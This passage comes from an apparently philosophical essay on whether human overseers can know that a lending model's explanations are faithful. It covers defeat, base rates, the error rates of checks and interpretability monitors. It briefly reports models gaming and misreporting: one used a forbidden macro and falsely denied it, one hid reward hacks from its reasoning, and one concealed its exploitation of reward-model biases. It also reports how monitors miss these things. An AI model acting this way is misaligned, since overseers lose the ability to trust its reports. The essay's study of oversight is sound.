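Goldman's own solution is that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the person had no other reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. Jones could have thought about what his parents told him. Goldman admits that Jones would have lost some true beliefs by doing so, but Jones had no way of knowing that.

Goldman's "available" processes include recalling evidence one already has and working out what follows from it, but not gathering new evidence. His condition therefore distinguishes the two versions of Ana's story. In version A, she has nothing to recall. In version B, she would only have to apply the audit to the file in front of her to stop believing the explanation.

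Beddor gives a counterexample to each half of this account. In one, Harry sees a tree and believes that it is there. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger would have advised in 1975, when Unger was a thoroughgoing sceptic, and he admires Unger so much that he would follow the advice. If Harry had thought of Unger, he would have suspended judgement about the tree. His belief is therefore unjustified on Goldman's condition, although he has no good reason to doubt it and isn't thinking about Unger.

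The other counterexample matters more for oversight. Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening. Victor, the head of the department, then tells him that it has cancelled the search. Clarence hates Victor so much that he could never believe anything Victor said, however long he thought about it. No available process would have changed Clarence's mind, so his belief that there will be an opening is justified under Goldman's condition. By the same reasoning, an overseer who ignored an audit that might have persuaded her would lose her justification, while one too loyal to the model's developer to be persuaded would keep hers.

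Graham and Lyons respond by asking what the person has warrant to believe instead of what she *would* have believed. On their account, she has warrant for a claim if a suitably reliable process is available to her that would probably output that claim, using only states she is already in. She doesn't have to believe the output. Someone who knows that two lines in an optical illusion are equal still has a visual process that outputs "unequal". Similarly, the loyal overseer understands what the audit reports and can see what it implies about her files, so she has warrant to doubt them even if she never will. Harry's belief is safe from this objection, because his habit of obeying Unger gives him no warrant to doubt the tree. The weak point is the word "available". If Clarence's hatred stopped him from even processing what Victor said, it would be hard to maintain that the process was available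 to him.

The repair also allows for degrees, which is realistic because people may forget an audit they read only once. Graham and Lyons describe Chuck, who believes that he has never owned a weapon but would remember, if he thought about it, that his parents once gave him some throwing stars. How far this weakens his justification depends on how easily he could recall it. An audit that Ana read this morning therefore weakens her justification a lot, while one she skimmed three years ago weakens it less.

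Beddor prefers to explain defeat through reasons, so that a person's belief loses its justification if she has a good enough reason to abandon it. *Reasons for Reliabilism* then analyses reasons in reliabilist terms. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) is cautiously optimistic about theories that combine reliability with evidence in this way. Ana is not justified in version B on any of these repairs.

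### Knowing unreasonably

It is less clear that an overseer who ignored the audit would lose her *knowledge*. Lasonen Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, argues that people can keep knowledge despite strong evidence against it. In her example, Suzy sees that an object is red. A trustworthy authority then tells her, wrongly, that red trick lighting would make anything in the room look red, and she stubbornly keeps her belief. On Lasonen Aarnio's view, the belief is still safe, because Suzy could not easily have been wrong when she formed it and keeping it adds no new risk of error.

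On this view, Suzy lacks reasonableness, which means following policies that generally lead to knowledge. Someone who sticks to her beliefs when she hears such warnings will do the same when the warnings are correct. Suzy therefore deserves criticism even though she knows. Lasonen Aarnio compares her to a mountaineer who reaches a difficult summit only because she took no spare gas and turned back dangerously late. The climb is a real achievement, but this is a bad way to climb mountains.

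Lasonen Aarnio allows that a person may lose knowledge if the new evidence could easily have led her to believe, falsely, the opposite. Oddly, the view then implies that Ben might no longer know that his explanation was accurate if he took the mistaken audit seriously enough to nearly conclude that the explanation was unfaithful, but would still know if he was too stubborn to consider the audit.

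*Reliabilism and Defeat* defends the more common view that the evidence does remove knowledge. If Ben still knows that the first explanation is accurate, he can infer that the audit is misleading about that file. He can then do the same for the next 200 files and conclude that the audit is wrong, using only the explanations it called into question. Ben would be right, but Ana could reason the same way with the same confidence and be badly wrong. People also constantly have to choose which evidence to attend to, and if ignored evidence made no difference, they could justify a belief by attending only to the points in its favour.

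These are strong reasons to deny that Ben is still justified. They are weaker against the claim that he still *knows*, because Lasonen Aarnio already accepts that such a person is reasoning badly, and could say that his inference about the audit is unreasonable too. But her argument helps only people who had knowledge to begin with. Suzy did and Ben did, whereas Ana may not have had any in version A. The possible combinations are as follows, taking safety in the sense that counts Ana's possible mistakes about other files:

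| View | Ana, version A | Ana, version B | Ben, after the mistaken audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe belief is knowledge, even if she ignores evidence against it | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Knows, unreasonably |
| Knowledge requires safety, and evidence can remove it | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | No longer knows |
| Henry and Ana both know, and evidence can't remove knowledge | Knows | Knows, unreasonably | Knows, unreasonably |
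| Henry and Ana both know, but evidence can remove knowledge | Knows | Doesn't know | No longer knows |

The last view is the only one on which the audit determines whether Ana knows. That view requires an ability that made her right in version A, but it is hard to say what that ability could be.

### The audit she should have read

Suppose the audit has been in Ana's inbox for a month and she hasn't opened it. Sanford Goldberg's *Should have known* says that a person should have known a fact when three conditions hold: someone else legitimately expects something of her, she could meet that expectation only by knowing the fact, and she doesn't know it. Such expectations often come with a job. A patient can expect a doctor to keep up with medicine, and a refused applicant can surely expect the person reviewing the refusal to know that the model usually misreports its reasons. The EU's requirement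 that overseers understand what a system can and cannot do also supports this expectation.

Goldberg also argues, in *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016), that such evidence can remove a person's justification even though she doesn't have the evidence. Benton's *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had* examines the underlying principle that a belief can be no more justified than it would have been if the person had obtained the evidence and responded rationally. If this principle is right, Ana is no more justified when she hasn't read the audit than she is in version B.

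Benton finds the principle strange, because the overseer's justification would have fallen before she opened the audit, and reading it would make no further difference. Goldberg could reply that her justification falls a little before she reads the audit and further when she does, but he would then have to explain how much it falls each time. Benton also argues that a person can know something even though she should have had better evidence. For example, a teacher miscounts her class but correctly concludes that she has enough handouts. She seems to know that she has enough, although it is fair to say that she should have counted correctly.

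Benton also objects that not every reasonable expectation creates an obligation. Editors may expect a professor's report within a week because she has never taken longer, but she breaks no rule if the next one is late. This is less of a problem in Ana's case, because her employer or the law can make reading audits part of her job. Cases where the evidence doesn't exist are harder for Goldberg. If nobody has audited a model, an applicant may still expect its overseer to know how faithful its explanations are, but there is no audit that the overseer failed to read. Many overseers may be in this position, because the leading developers publish little about faithfulness.

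Others deny that missing evidence affects justification at all. Graham and Lyons point out that an unopened encyclopedia gives its owner no warrant for believing its contents. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes Conee and Feldman, who hold that justification depends on the evidence a person does have, and that irresponsible behaviour can therefore lead to justified beliefs. In his later *Normative expectations in epistemology*, Goldberg still favours the view that missing evidence removes justification, but he doesn't claim to have vindicated it.

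Conee and Feldman's position seems to be a better account of Ana's belief because it distinguishes bad reasoning from neglect. In version B, she reasons badly from what she has read. If she leaves the audit unopened, she may reason well from the evidence she has, but she has neglected her job. If the bank never sent her the audit, the bank is at fault for the neglect. For the applicants, though, an unread audit is no better than none, because Ana will keep accepting the same explanations as in version A.

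### What would restore her justification

A person can regain her justification by learning something that removes her reason for doubt. Alice could trust her eyes again if a second optometrist showed her that the first had mixed up two patients' results. Ana can't dismiss her audit in the same way, because it is correct. She needs evidence that its general finding doesn't apply to this file.

Evidence about a narrower class of cases can give an overseer good reason to believe an explanation, even when she knows that many are unfaithful. Suppose the audit has an appendix showing that when the debts are very large, 98 of 100 explanations are faithful. If Ana has read it and checks that this applicant's debts are that large, she has good reason to believe the explanation. Unlike in version A, she would not have accepted the same text about a smaller debt, so the 98% figure now applies to how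 she decides what to believe.

The other source is a check on this explanation. In version C, Ana reruns the application with a different postcode and the model still refuses it. This answers the doubt that the audit raised, provided the model's decisions don't vary much from run to run. It doesn't show that debt was the reason, since something else the explanation leaves out, such as the applicant's religion, might have decided the case. If she also lowers the debts and the model approves the loan, she has direct evidence that they mattered.

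Rereading the explanation, confirming the debt figures again or asking the model whether it meant what it wrote won't help, because she could expect the same results if the postcode had decided the refusal. She also has to base her belief on the check's result. If she runs the check, ignores a result that supports the explanation, and believes the explanation because it is well written, her belief is no better justified than before. She would be ignoring relevant evidence, as she would be if she ignored the audit.

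### Whether to tell overseers

On some views, then, telling overseers about unfaithful explanations can cost them knowledge. It would be a poor reason for a bank to keep its audit quiet. Suppose that Ana reviews all 2,000 refusals in which the model cited debt, of which 600 have faithful explanations, and that she responds sensibly to whatever she has been told:

| What Ana has read | Faithful explanations she accepts | Unfaithful explanations she accepts |
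|---|---|---|
| Nothing (version A) | 600 | 1,400 |
| The audit's headline finding | 0 | 0 |
| The headline and the appendix on large debts | 98 | 2 |

The headline finding leads Ana to give up 600 true beliefs and 1,400 false ones. Anyone who thinks that she had knowledge in version A must add that she loses 600 pieces of knowledge. With the appendix, she regains some of the true beliefs, and nearly all the explanations she accepts are accurate. Lasonen Aarnio's account of reasonable policies explains why Ana should heed the audit even though it is misleading about some files. She can't tell in advance which files those are, and a habit of dismissing such warnings would lead her wrong far more often than right.

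But a mistaken audit can do harm. If Ben responded sensibly to his, he would give up many true beliefs and avoid hardly any false ones. Banks therefore have good reason to check their audits as carefully as their models.

Overseers may also respond less sensibly than the table assumes. The radiologists in the experiment with fake tumours still misdiagnosed many of the altered scans after the researchers had warned them. Looking for tampering in an image is a different task from Ana's, but the result suggests that people still make many errors when they are given only a warning. Ana also can't suspend judgement about the loan itself, because the applicant is waiting for an answer. If she can't test the explanation, she can set it aside and decide from the file whether to approve the loan.

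## What a check adds: base rates and error rates

In version C, Ana reruns the application with a different postcode and the model refuses it again, so the explanation passes her check. How confident she should now be depends on three numbers:

- b, the base rate, is the share of explanations like this one that are faithful.
- s is the chance that a faithful explanation passes the check.
- f is the chance that an unfaithful explanation passes it.

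Among all the explanations she might check, a share bs are faithful and pass, and a share (1 − b)f are unfaithful and pass. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a passed explanation is faithful is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

Suppose that 2,000 new refusals arrive and 500 of their explanations are faithful. That makes b 0.25, slightly below the 30% of the year before. If s is 0.9, 450 of the faithful explanations pass. The value of the check then depends on how many of the 1,500 unfaithful ones pass too:

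| f | Unfaithful explanations that pass | Probability that a passed explanation is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,350 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 450 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 75 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 4 or 5 | 0.99 |

When f is 0.9, nine in ten explanations pass the check whether or not they are faithful, so a pass is no evidence that an explanation is faithful. Ana runs this kind of check when she compares the debt figures with the file.

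It is easier to see what a check contributes if we use odds. The odds that a passed explanation is faithful are

b/(1 − b) × s/f.

Ana starts with odds of 1 to 3. A check with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05 multiplies them by 18, giving odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. To reach 0.99, or 99 to 1, she needs a check that multiplies her starting odds by 297, so if s stays at 0.9, f has to be about 0.003. An overseer whose model gives faithful explanations 90% of the time starts at 9 to 1 and needs a factor of only 11, so an f of about 0.08 is enough. A bank with Ana's model therefore needs a check that passes unfaithful explanations 27 times less often than that overseer's check.

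Failing the check also tells Ana something. With f at 0.05, 1,475 explanations fail, and only 50 of them, about 3%, are faithful.

### Why unfaithful explanations weaken faithful ones

The ratio s/f also helps to explain how the other files can affect Ana's evidence when nothing is wrong with hers. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, set out the measure behind this argument. A signal R carries the information that S is the case if R is more likely when S is true than when it is false, and it carries more information the larger the ratio

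P(R | S) / P(R | not-S).

If R is "the explanation passes the check" and S is "the explanation is faithful", this ratio is s/f.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga compare fake videos to harmless milk snakes, which have the same bright bands as venomous coral snakes. A predator that can't tell the two apart learns less from bright bands than it would if only coral snakes had them, even though the coral snakes themselves are unchanged. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, similarly argues that fakes can interfere with knowledge without changing true beliefs.

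In one version of Fallis's argument, a video of a politician committing a crime has a 0.9 probability of being true before deepfakes exist and 0.5 afterwards. The odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so if politicians commit crimes as often as before, the ratio is a ninth of what it was. The video may still be very informative. If only one politician in 100 had committed such a crime, a video that raises the probability to 0.5 has a ratio of 99. Ana's text is much less informative, because it would read the same if the postcode had caused the refusal, so its ratio is about 1.

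Atencia-Linares and Artiga agree that deepfakes make videos less informative but doubt that the threat is serious, because several mechanisms keep most signals honest. Some signals are physically hard to fake. When two funnel-web spiders compete for a web, each judges the other's weight from the vibrations, and a light spider can't shake the web like a heavy one. Other signals take more work to fake than to give honestly. When Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote, making a convincing deepfake took more work than filming a real event. Senders and receivers may also both benefit from accuracy, and receivers may punish senders who cheat.

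These mechanisms protect AI explanations less well. A model's text is hard to fake, like the spider's signal, only if the model needs the text to do the task, and it probably doesn't need it to refuse a loan. A stock sentence about debt is just as easy to produce when it is false. Punishment works only when someone catches the fake, and it can backfire. In Google DeepMind's small training run, where the process could penalise the reasoning text, the model became more likely to leave its hacks out of it.

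### Rerunning and predicting

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a rerun like Ana's. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, which seemed like an obvious trigger, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. The rerun had ruled out a plausible explanation, but the researchers needed other evidence to find a better one.

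Rerunning has no general error rate because each rerun tests only the input that someone thinks to change. The rate depends on which hidden influences a particular model responds to and how many of them the overseer tests.

Lowering the applicant's debts is a weaker check than it seems. If the model weighs debts more heavily at some addresses, lowering them would turn many of the refusals that the postcode decided into approvals. The check would show that debt mattered, but both faithful and unfaithful explanations would pass.

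Ana could also use the explanation to predict the model's decisions in new cases. If debt was the reason, the model should refuse an applicant with the same debts at any address and approve one with small debts even at a bad address. She has to choose cases in which the rival explanations predict different decisions. If an applicant has large debts and a postcode that the model penalises, both explanations predict a refusal, so seeing one doesn't help her choose between them.

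The new cases should also be small variations on the file in front of her. Across all the bank's refusals, "debt decides" is a poor predictor, because the postcode decides most of them. Ana's explanation would therefore fail a test on a random sample of applications, even though it is accurate about this applicant.

### When two checks make the same mistake

A second check can help a great deal. Suppose Ana has two checks, each with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and their errors are independent. An unfaithful explanation then passes both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and a faithful one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If b is 0.25, an explanation that passes both has about a 0.99 probability of being faithful. However, 19% of faithful explanations now fail at least one check.

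If the two checks always err together, the second leaves the probability at 0.86. The errors of real checks will often overlap only partly. If half of the unfaithful explanations that pass one check also pass the other, while errors on faithful explanations remain independent, the probability is about 0.92.

Repeating the same rerun can remove one kind of error but not another. Suppose the model's decisions vary from run to run, and a refusal caused by the postcode would still occur in 30% of runs with a different postcode. One rerun then passes 30% of the unfaithful explanations. If Ana does five reruns and requires a refusal in each, only about 0.2% pass. If refusals caused by debt recur in 98% of runs, about 90% of the faithful explanations still pass all five.

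But suppose that religion, rather than postcode, decided 5% of the refusals with unfaithful explanations. These applicants are refused every time, however often Ana changes the postcode. Her f can't fall below 0.05, so the probability can't rise much above 0.86, even after 1,000 reruns. She would do better by changing the applicant's religion once or twice.

### Tools that read internal activity

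A tool that reads the model's internal activity might catch influences that nobody thought to vary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first receives a snapshot of the studied model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and describes it in words. The second tries to recreate the numbers from the words alone. Training rewards the pair for recreating them accurately, on the assumption that a good description must preserve much of the information in the snapshot. The tools in the study recovered 60–80% of the variation in the numbers.

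The descriptions can reveal things a model leaves out of its text. In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview was supposed to write a program without using a macro (a kind of shortcut). It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it hadn't. The tool's descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the work, but the model's written output did not mention this.

However, the descriptions are also AI explanations, and many contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tool makes false claims about the text the model is reading "at a substantial rate", and that this rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. These results cover only claims that a researcher can check against the text.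 Researchers can't check claims about the model's reasons this way, so the error rate for those claims could be higher or lower.

The researchers therefore tested such claims indirectly. In one experiment, as Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the tool's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned the edited words back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The description evidently reflected something that affected the output, but the failures leave a lot unexplained.

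The researchers also used a second method to investigate a case in which Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator. They had rigged the tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and the second method, which traces causes inside the model, supported this. Two methods this different are less likely to share an error than two readings from one method, although both depend on the same model's internal activity.

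When an explanation passes the check, the error that matters most is a miss, where the tool fails to reveal a hidden influence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some evidence about misses from a study of whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. The tool flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which turned out to be conversations about designing tests. This gives a rough idea of its false alarm rate. But in one test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the tool found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed in its text. The researchers had sampled only 50 points in each long response, and the tool missed the suspicion even at points next to where the model had written it.

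If such a tool finds no problem, that is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation is complete. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that reading a model's internal activity can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". In the formula, f may be close to s when passing means only that the tool found nothing.

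Other tools look for one specific thing. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, small detectors trained on a model's internal activity, that can spot reward hacking as it happens. A probe for reward hacking would not help Ana, but someone could train a different probe to detect the influence of postcodes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested individual neurons as ready-made detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

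Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, states that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. More generally, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

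### Error rates from planted cases

To measure f, someone needs explanations already known to be unfaithful, and the usual way to get them is to plant the hidden influence. Even if the planted cases are realistic, it takes many of them to establish a very low error rate. If a check passes 2 of 50 unfaithful explanations, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.5% to 14%. For Ana, the probability would be 0.98 at the lower rate and 0.69 at the higher. To be reasonably sure that f is below 0.003, a bank would have to test about 1,000 unfaithful explanations and have none pass.

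Planted influences may also be easier to find than real ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI auditors a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal. Its training had included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Auditors with the new tool could find the root cause without seeing the training data, and the tool's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study.

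This is an impressive result, but the model had been trained on documents that named its hidden goal. A lender's model may have learned a bias against certain postcodes from thousands of past decisions, without any description of that bias in its training data. The result also depended on where in the network the researchers looked. At a later stage of processing, the same kind of tool produced output that mentioned particular biases but not the reward models that linked them.

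The rate f is an average over different kinds of unfaithful explanation, and the mix may differ between testing and ordinary use. Suppose a check passes only 2% of the explanations that hide a postcode, the influence the bank planted, but 60% of those that hide something else. If the second kind makes up a fifth of the unfaithful explanations Ana receives, her f is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.14. The probability that a passed explanation is faithful is then 0.69, compared with the 0.94 she would calculate from the planted cases alone.

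The base rate can change too. In a trial where half of the explanations are faithful, a check with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05 gives a probability of 0.95 that an explanation that passes is faithful. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, but the same check gives Ana only 0.86, because a smaller share of the explanations she sees are faithful.

Models may also behave differently in artificial tests. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but usually gave an even one if its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt altered this behaviour, and couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. An error rate measured in a setting this sensitive may not hold in others, even for the same model.

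A check's error rate can also depend on how the bank uses it. Suppose the bank's software has the model rewrite any explanation that fails, up to 20 times, until it passes. If the check judges each version independently and passes an unfaithful one 5% of the time, about 64% of the refusals with unfaithful explanations will eventually get one that passes. Nearly all of the faithful ones will pass too, so the probability that a passing explanation is faithful falls from 0.86 to 0.34. Rerunning the application with a different postcode doesn't have this weakness, because rewording the explanation won't change the decision.

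### A probability of 0.99 and a lottery ticket

If a model's explanations are faithful 99% of the time, an overseer who believes them all without checking has a 0.99 probability of being right about each one. Ana can reach the same probability from a base rate of 0.25 by using two good independent checks. Many philosophers would deny that the overseer who doesn't check knows that the explanation in front of her is faithful, however high the probability.

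Their reason comes from the lottery case, in which a ticket-holder's belief that she has lost is unsafe, and doesn't seem to be knowledge, however unlikely she was to win. Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, explains that the result would have changed if just a few different balls had been drawn. If unfaithful explanations turn up at random, an overseer with no check could just as easily have received one. The same is true of Ana when she relies on the finding that, for very large debts, 98 of 100 explanations are faithful. She has good reason to believe the explanation, but her belief is still unsafe on versions of safety that count her possible mistakes about other files.

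A passed check is a different kind of evidence from the statistic about large debts because its result depends on what caused this refusal. If the postcode had been the cause, the rerun would probably have ended in an approval, but the statistic would have been the same.

Ana needs the statistics s and f to know how strong the check's evidence is, but she is doing more than placing her explanation in a group where most are faithful. The check also gives her a new fact about this applicant, which she would probably not have obtained if the explanation had been unfaithful. A ticket-holder has no comparable fact until she looks up the winning number.

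Ochoa doubts that safety can explain the lottery cases at all. In her main example, an intergalactic lottery selects each digit of the winning number on a different planet, by a process that takes nearly 5,000 years. On one planet, fungus grows across enormous platforms until it happens to form a digit. Annie correctly believes, purely because of the odds, that her ticket has lost. Her number differs from the winning one in every digit, so she would have won only if the process had turned out differently on every planet. Her belief is therefore safe, but she still doesn't seem to know that she has lost.

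A defender of safety could count even such remote possibilities as close. Ochoa replies that this would rule out ordinary knowledge. Annie also knows that her ticket is next to a box in a drawer, although her boyfriend might have swapped it for a copy. The swap would have taken a far smaller change than a different result on every planet, so if the different result is close enough to rule out knowledge, the swap is too, and Annie doesn't know where her ticket is.

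If Ochoa is right, a favourable statistic might not give an overseer knowledge, even when she could not easily have received one of the rare unfaithful explanations. Annie's odds would have been the same if her ticket had won. A check that responds to the particular case avoids that problem.

But a check of this kind doesn't always make a belief safe. Suppose one check passes a random 5% of unfaithful explanations because the model's output is noisy, and another passes only the 5% that hide the influence of religion. After either check, the probability that Ana's explanation is faithful is 0.86. If the postcode could easily have decided this refusal, the first check could easily have passed the explanation, but the second would have caught it. The second check protects her belief about this refusal as long as religion could not easily have decided it. To tell which kind of check she has,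 Ana would need to know which unfaithful explanations it passes, as well as how many.

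## Whether oversight needs knowledge or only a low rate of error

If Ana is right about 99 explanations in 100, the bank may not care whether philosophers would say she knows each one is accurate. It employs her to catch refusals that should be overturned, and a reviewer who catches nearly all of them seems to be doing her job. But she also has to decide what to do about each applicant, and some philosophers think people should act only on what they know.

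### Acting on what one knows

Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, start from the way people criticise each other. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing it is safe is negligent, even if he is very confident and the needle turns out to be safe. A sous-chef told to take the cake out when it is done shows poor judgement if he takes it out without knowing whether it is done. Hawthorne and Stanley conclude that a person should treat something as a reason for acting only if she knows it.

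Hawthorne and Stanley also describe someone who holds a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a $5,000 first prize and is offered one cent for it. She will almost certainly lose, but it would be absurd for her to reason that she is going to lose, so a cent is better than nothing. They think this is because she doesn't know that she will lose.

The principle is about reasons, so a person can break it and still do the right thing. A surgeon may be right to perform a risky operation but wrong to do it on the grounds that the patient won't die. Knowledge also matters most when the best option would be different if the claim in question were false. Ana's choice usually depends on whether the explanation is accurate, since she should uphold a refusal based on debt and reconsider one based on postcode. But if an applicant's debts are so large that the bank's own rules require a refusal, she should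 uphold it whether or not the explanation is accurate.

Knowledge still matters for the letter Ana sends. Hawthorne and Stanley compare their principle to a similar one for assertion, that people should say only what they know. If Ana writes that the bank refused the loan because of debt, the applicant may spend two years paying it off and then be refused again because of the postcode.

According to Hawthorne and Stanley, someone who acts without knowledge has a good excuse if nobody could expect her to realise that she lacked it, but not if she did realise. So if Ana lacks knowledge in version A, where she hasn't heard about the other refusals, she has an excuse, but in version B, where she has read the audit, she doesn't. Even when someone has an excuse, the other person can still have a complaint. In another of their examples, Hannah remarries five years after her husband goes missing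 in a war, reasonably assuming that he is dead. When he comes home, he can fairly object that she didn't know.

*Must We Act Only on What We Know?* observes that the principle is controversial mainly because it implies that only knowledge can warrant acting on a belief. Fake-barn cases show why people might resist this. If Henry needs shelter from a storm and runs to the one real barn, he seems to have done nothing wrong, even if he doesn't know it is a barn. Hawthorne and Stanley could say that he has an excellent excuse for acting without knowledge, but he doesn't seem to need an excuse.

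Knowledge may also not be enough when a mistake would be terrible. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, describes a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and knows which kidney is diseased. She should still check the notes before removing it. Some defenders of the knowledge norm would say that she doesn't know, because whether someone knows depends partly on how much is at stake. On that view, Ana could know that an explanation is accurate when the loan is for a bicycle but not when it is for a house, even with the same evidence. It seems simpler to say that high stakes call for more checking, whether or not the overseer knows.

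The knowledge norm is less strict than it first appears, because Hawthorne and Stanley let people act on what they know about the chances. A driver at a fork may turn left because three of the five people she asked said the restaurant is that way, even though she doesn't know that it is. But knowing that something is likely often justifies a different action from knowing that it is true. Someone who knows that rain is likely takes an umbrella on her walk, but she would stay at home if she knew that it would rain. Similarly, if Ana knows that six in seven explanations that pass her check are faithful, she could uphold the refusal, tell the applicant that debt was *probably* the reason and offer a second review.

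Ana can then follow the norm without knowing that any particular explanation is accurate. But she has to know the chance, or at least the facts that support it, and in version A she has no idea how many of the explanations are faithful.

### Trusting a model and the Blue Bus

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies the knowledge norm to AI. Under this norm, people should stop inquiring and act only when they know. Vandenburgh takes trusting a model to mean treating its output as enough for belief, without further inquiry, so a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. The argument would also apply to a model's explanations, since they are outputs too.

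Vandenburgh then argues that a reliable model may not put anyone in that position, and compares it to a hypothetical court case. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80% of the city's buses. A court that always blamed the largest company would be right far more often than wrong. Yet the figure doesn't justify holding the company liable or giving up the search for witnesses, because it isn't directly connected to this crash.

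The case resembles the lottery problem, but it also shows why an institution might care about more than a low error rate. David Enoch and colleagues have argued that verdicts based on market share would give drivers less reason to be careful, because the court would blame the same company whoever caused the crash. Likewise, if a bank accepted every explanation because the supplier's average accuracy was good, the supplier would have no reason to get a particular explanation right except to keep up the average.

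Vandenburgh similarly argues that we shouldn't trust someone who says what he knows 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%. A model whose explanations are faithful 90% of the time would be much like him, except that it might not intend to deceive. Most people would still listen to such a person if they could check what he said, but they wouldn't believe him without checking.

Vandenburgh uses safety as the test of when a model gives knowledge, and suggests that a mistake is a close possibility when its probability is above some threshold. Suppose a model can recognise Covid but also mistakes SARS for it. The model's diagnoses can still be safe where SARS is very rare, but even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe in a hospital with many SARS patients, because each patient could easily have had SARS instead. Ana's belief in version A is clearly unsafe by this test.

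The threshold brings knowledge much closer to a low rate of error, but it doesn't fit well with the Blue Bus case. If other companies own 20% of the buses, the chance that one of them was responsible is probably above the threshold. If Blue Bus ran 99.9999% of the buses, that chance would be below the threshold, and a court could know who was responsible from the market share alone. Vandenburgh denies that anyone can know such a thing from bare statistics, so something other than the threshold has to explain why, and the obvious candidate is a check on the particular case.

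The argument also applies only to people who rely on the output without looking further. Vandenburgh accepts that users can treat an output as one factor among several, which is presumably what most banks and hospitals want from an overseer. Ana can read the explanation, run a check and look at the file without trusting the model in this strong sense. So the argument supports having overseers more than it supports requiring them to know that each explanation is accurate.

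### Relying on dependable processes

Computational reliabilism is less demanding. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018 for computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. They argue that a person can be justified in believing a result without understanding how the computer reached it, if the process is reliable. They look for a history of success, evidence of robustness and the support of experts in the field as well as good test scores, because a system may do worse in ordinary use than in tests. Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the approach to medical AI in 2021.

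There is a good case that oversight needs only a low rate of error. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and waiting for that explanation would not have helped their patients. An institution can also measure how reliable a department is, but not whether it has knowledge.

Reliabilists can also explain why a strange-looking explanation need not be a cause for concern. Vandenburgh, though a critic, gives an example that helps them. A model has to work out whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

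z = x + 0.3xy

and answers that x is 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, so the model is always right. A faithful explanation for x = 1 and y = 1 would report that y entered the calculation, but y never changes the answer. An overseer who rejected every output with an irrelevant factor in its explanation would be rejecting a perfect model.

The approach is harder to apply to explanations than to predictions. A hospital can compare a model's diagnoses with what later happened to the patients, and a bank can see which borrowers repaid, but these checks don't show whether the explanations were faithful. Ana's bank might have ten years of excellent lending results and no record of how often debt was the real reason for a refusal.

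A process can also be reliable overall but useless. Vandenburgh points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right about 98% of the time. Similarly, if 98% of a system's explanations are faithful, an overseer who accepts every one unread is right 98% of the time but never catches an unfaithful one. A reliabilist can respond by measuring separately how often the overseer accepts unfaithful explanations and how often they flag faithful ones. But someone still has to decide how many needless investigations are justified to catch one error, and that can't be decided by measuring reliability.

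### Counting the cost of mistakes

Institutions usually make that decision by comparing policies, which are rules for handling many cases, such as accepting any explanation that passes a certain check. The bank asks what a policy's mistakes will cost over a year, without asking whether Ana knows anything about a particular file.

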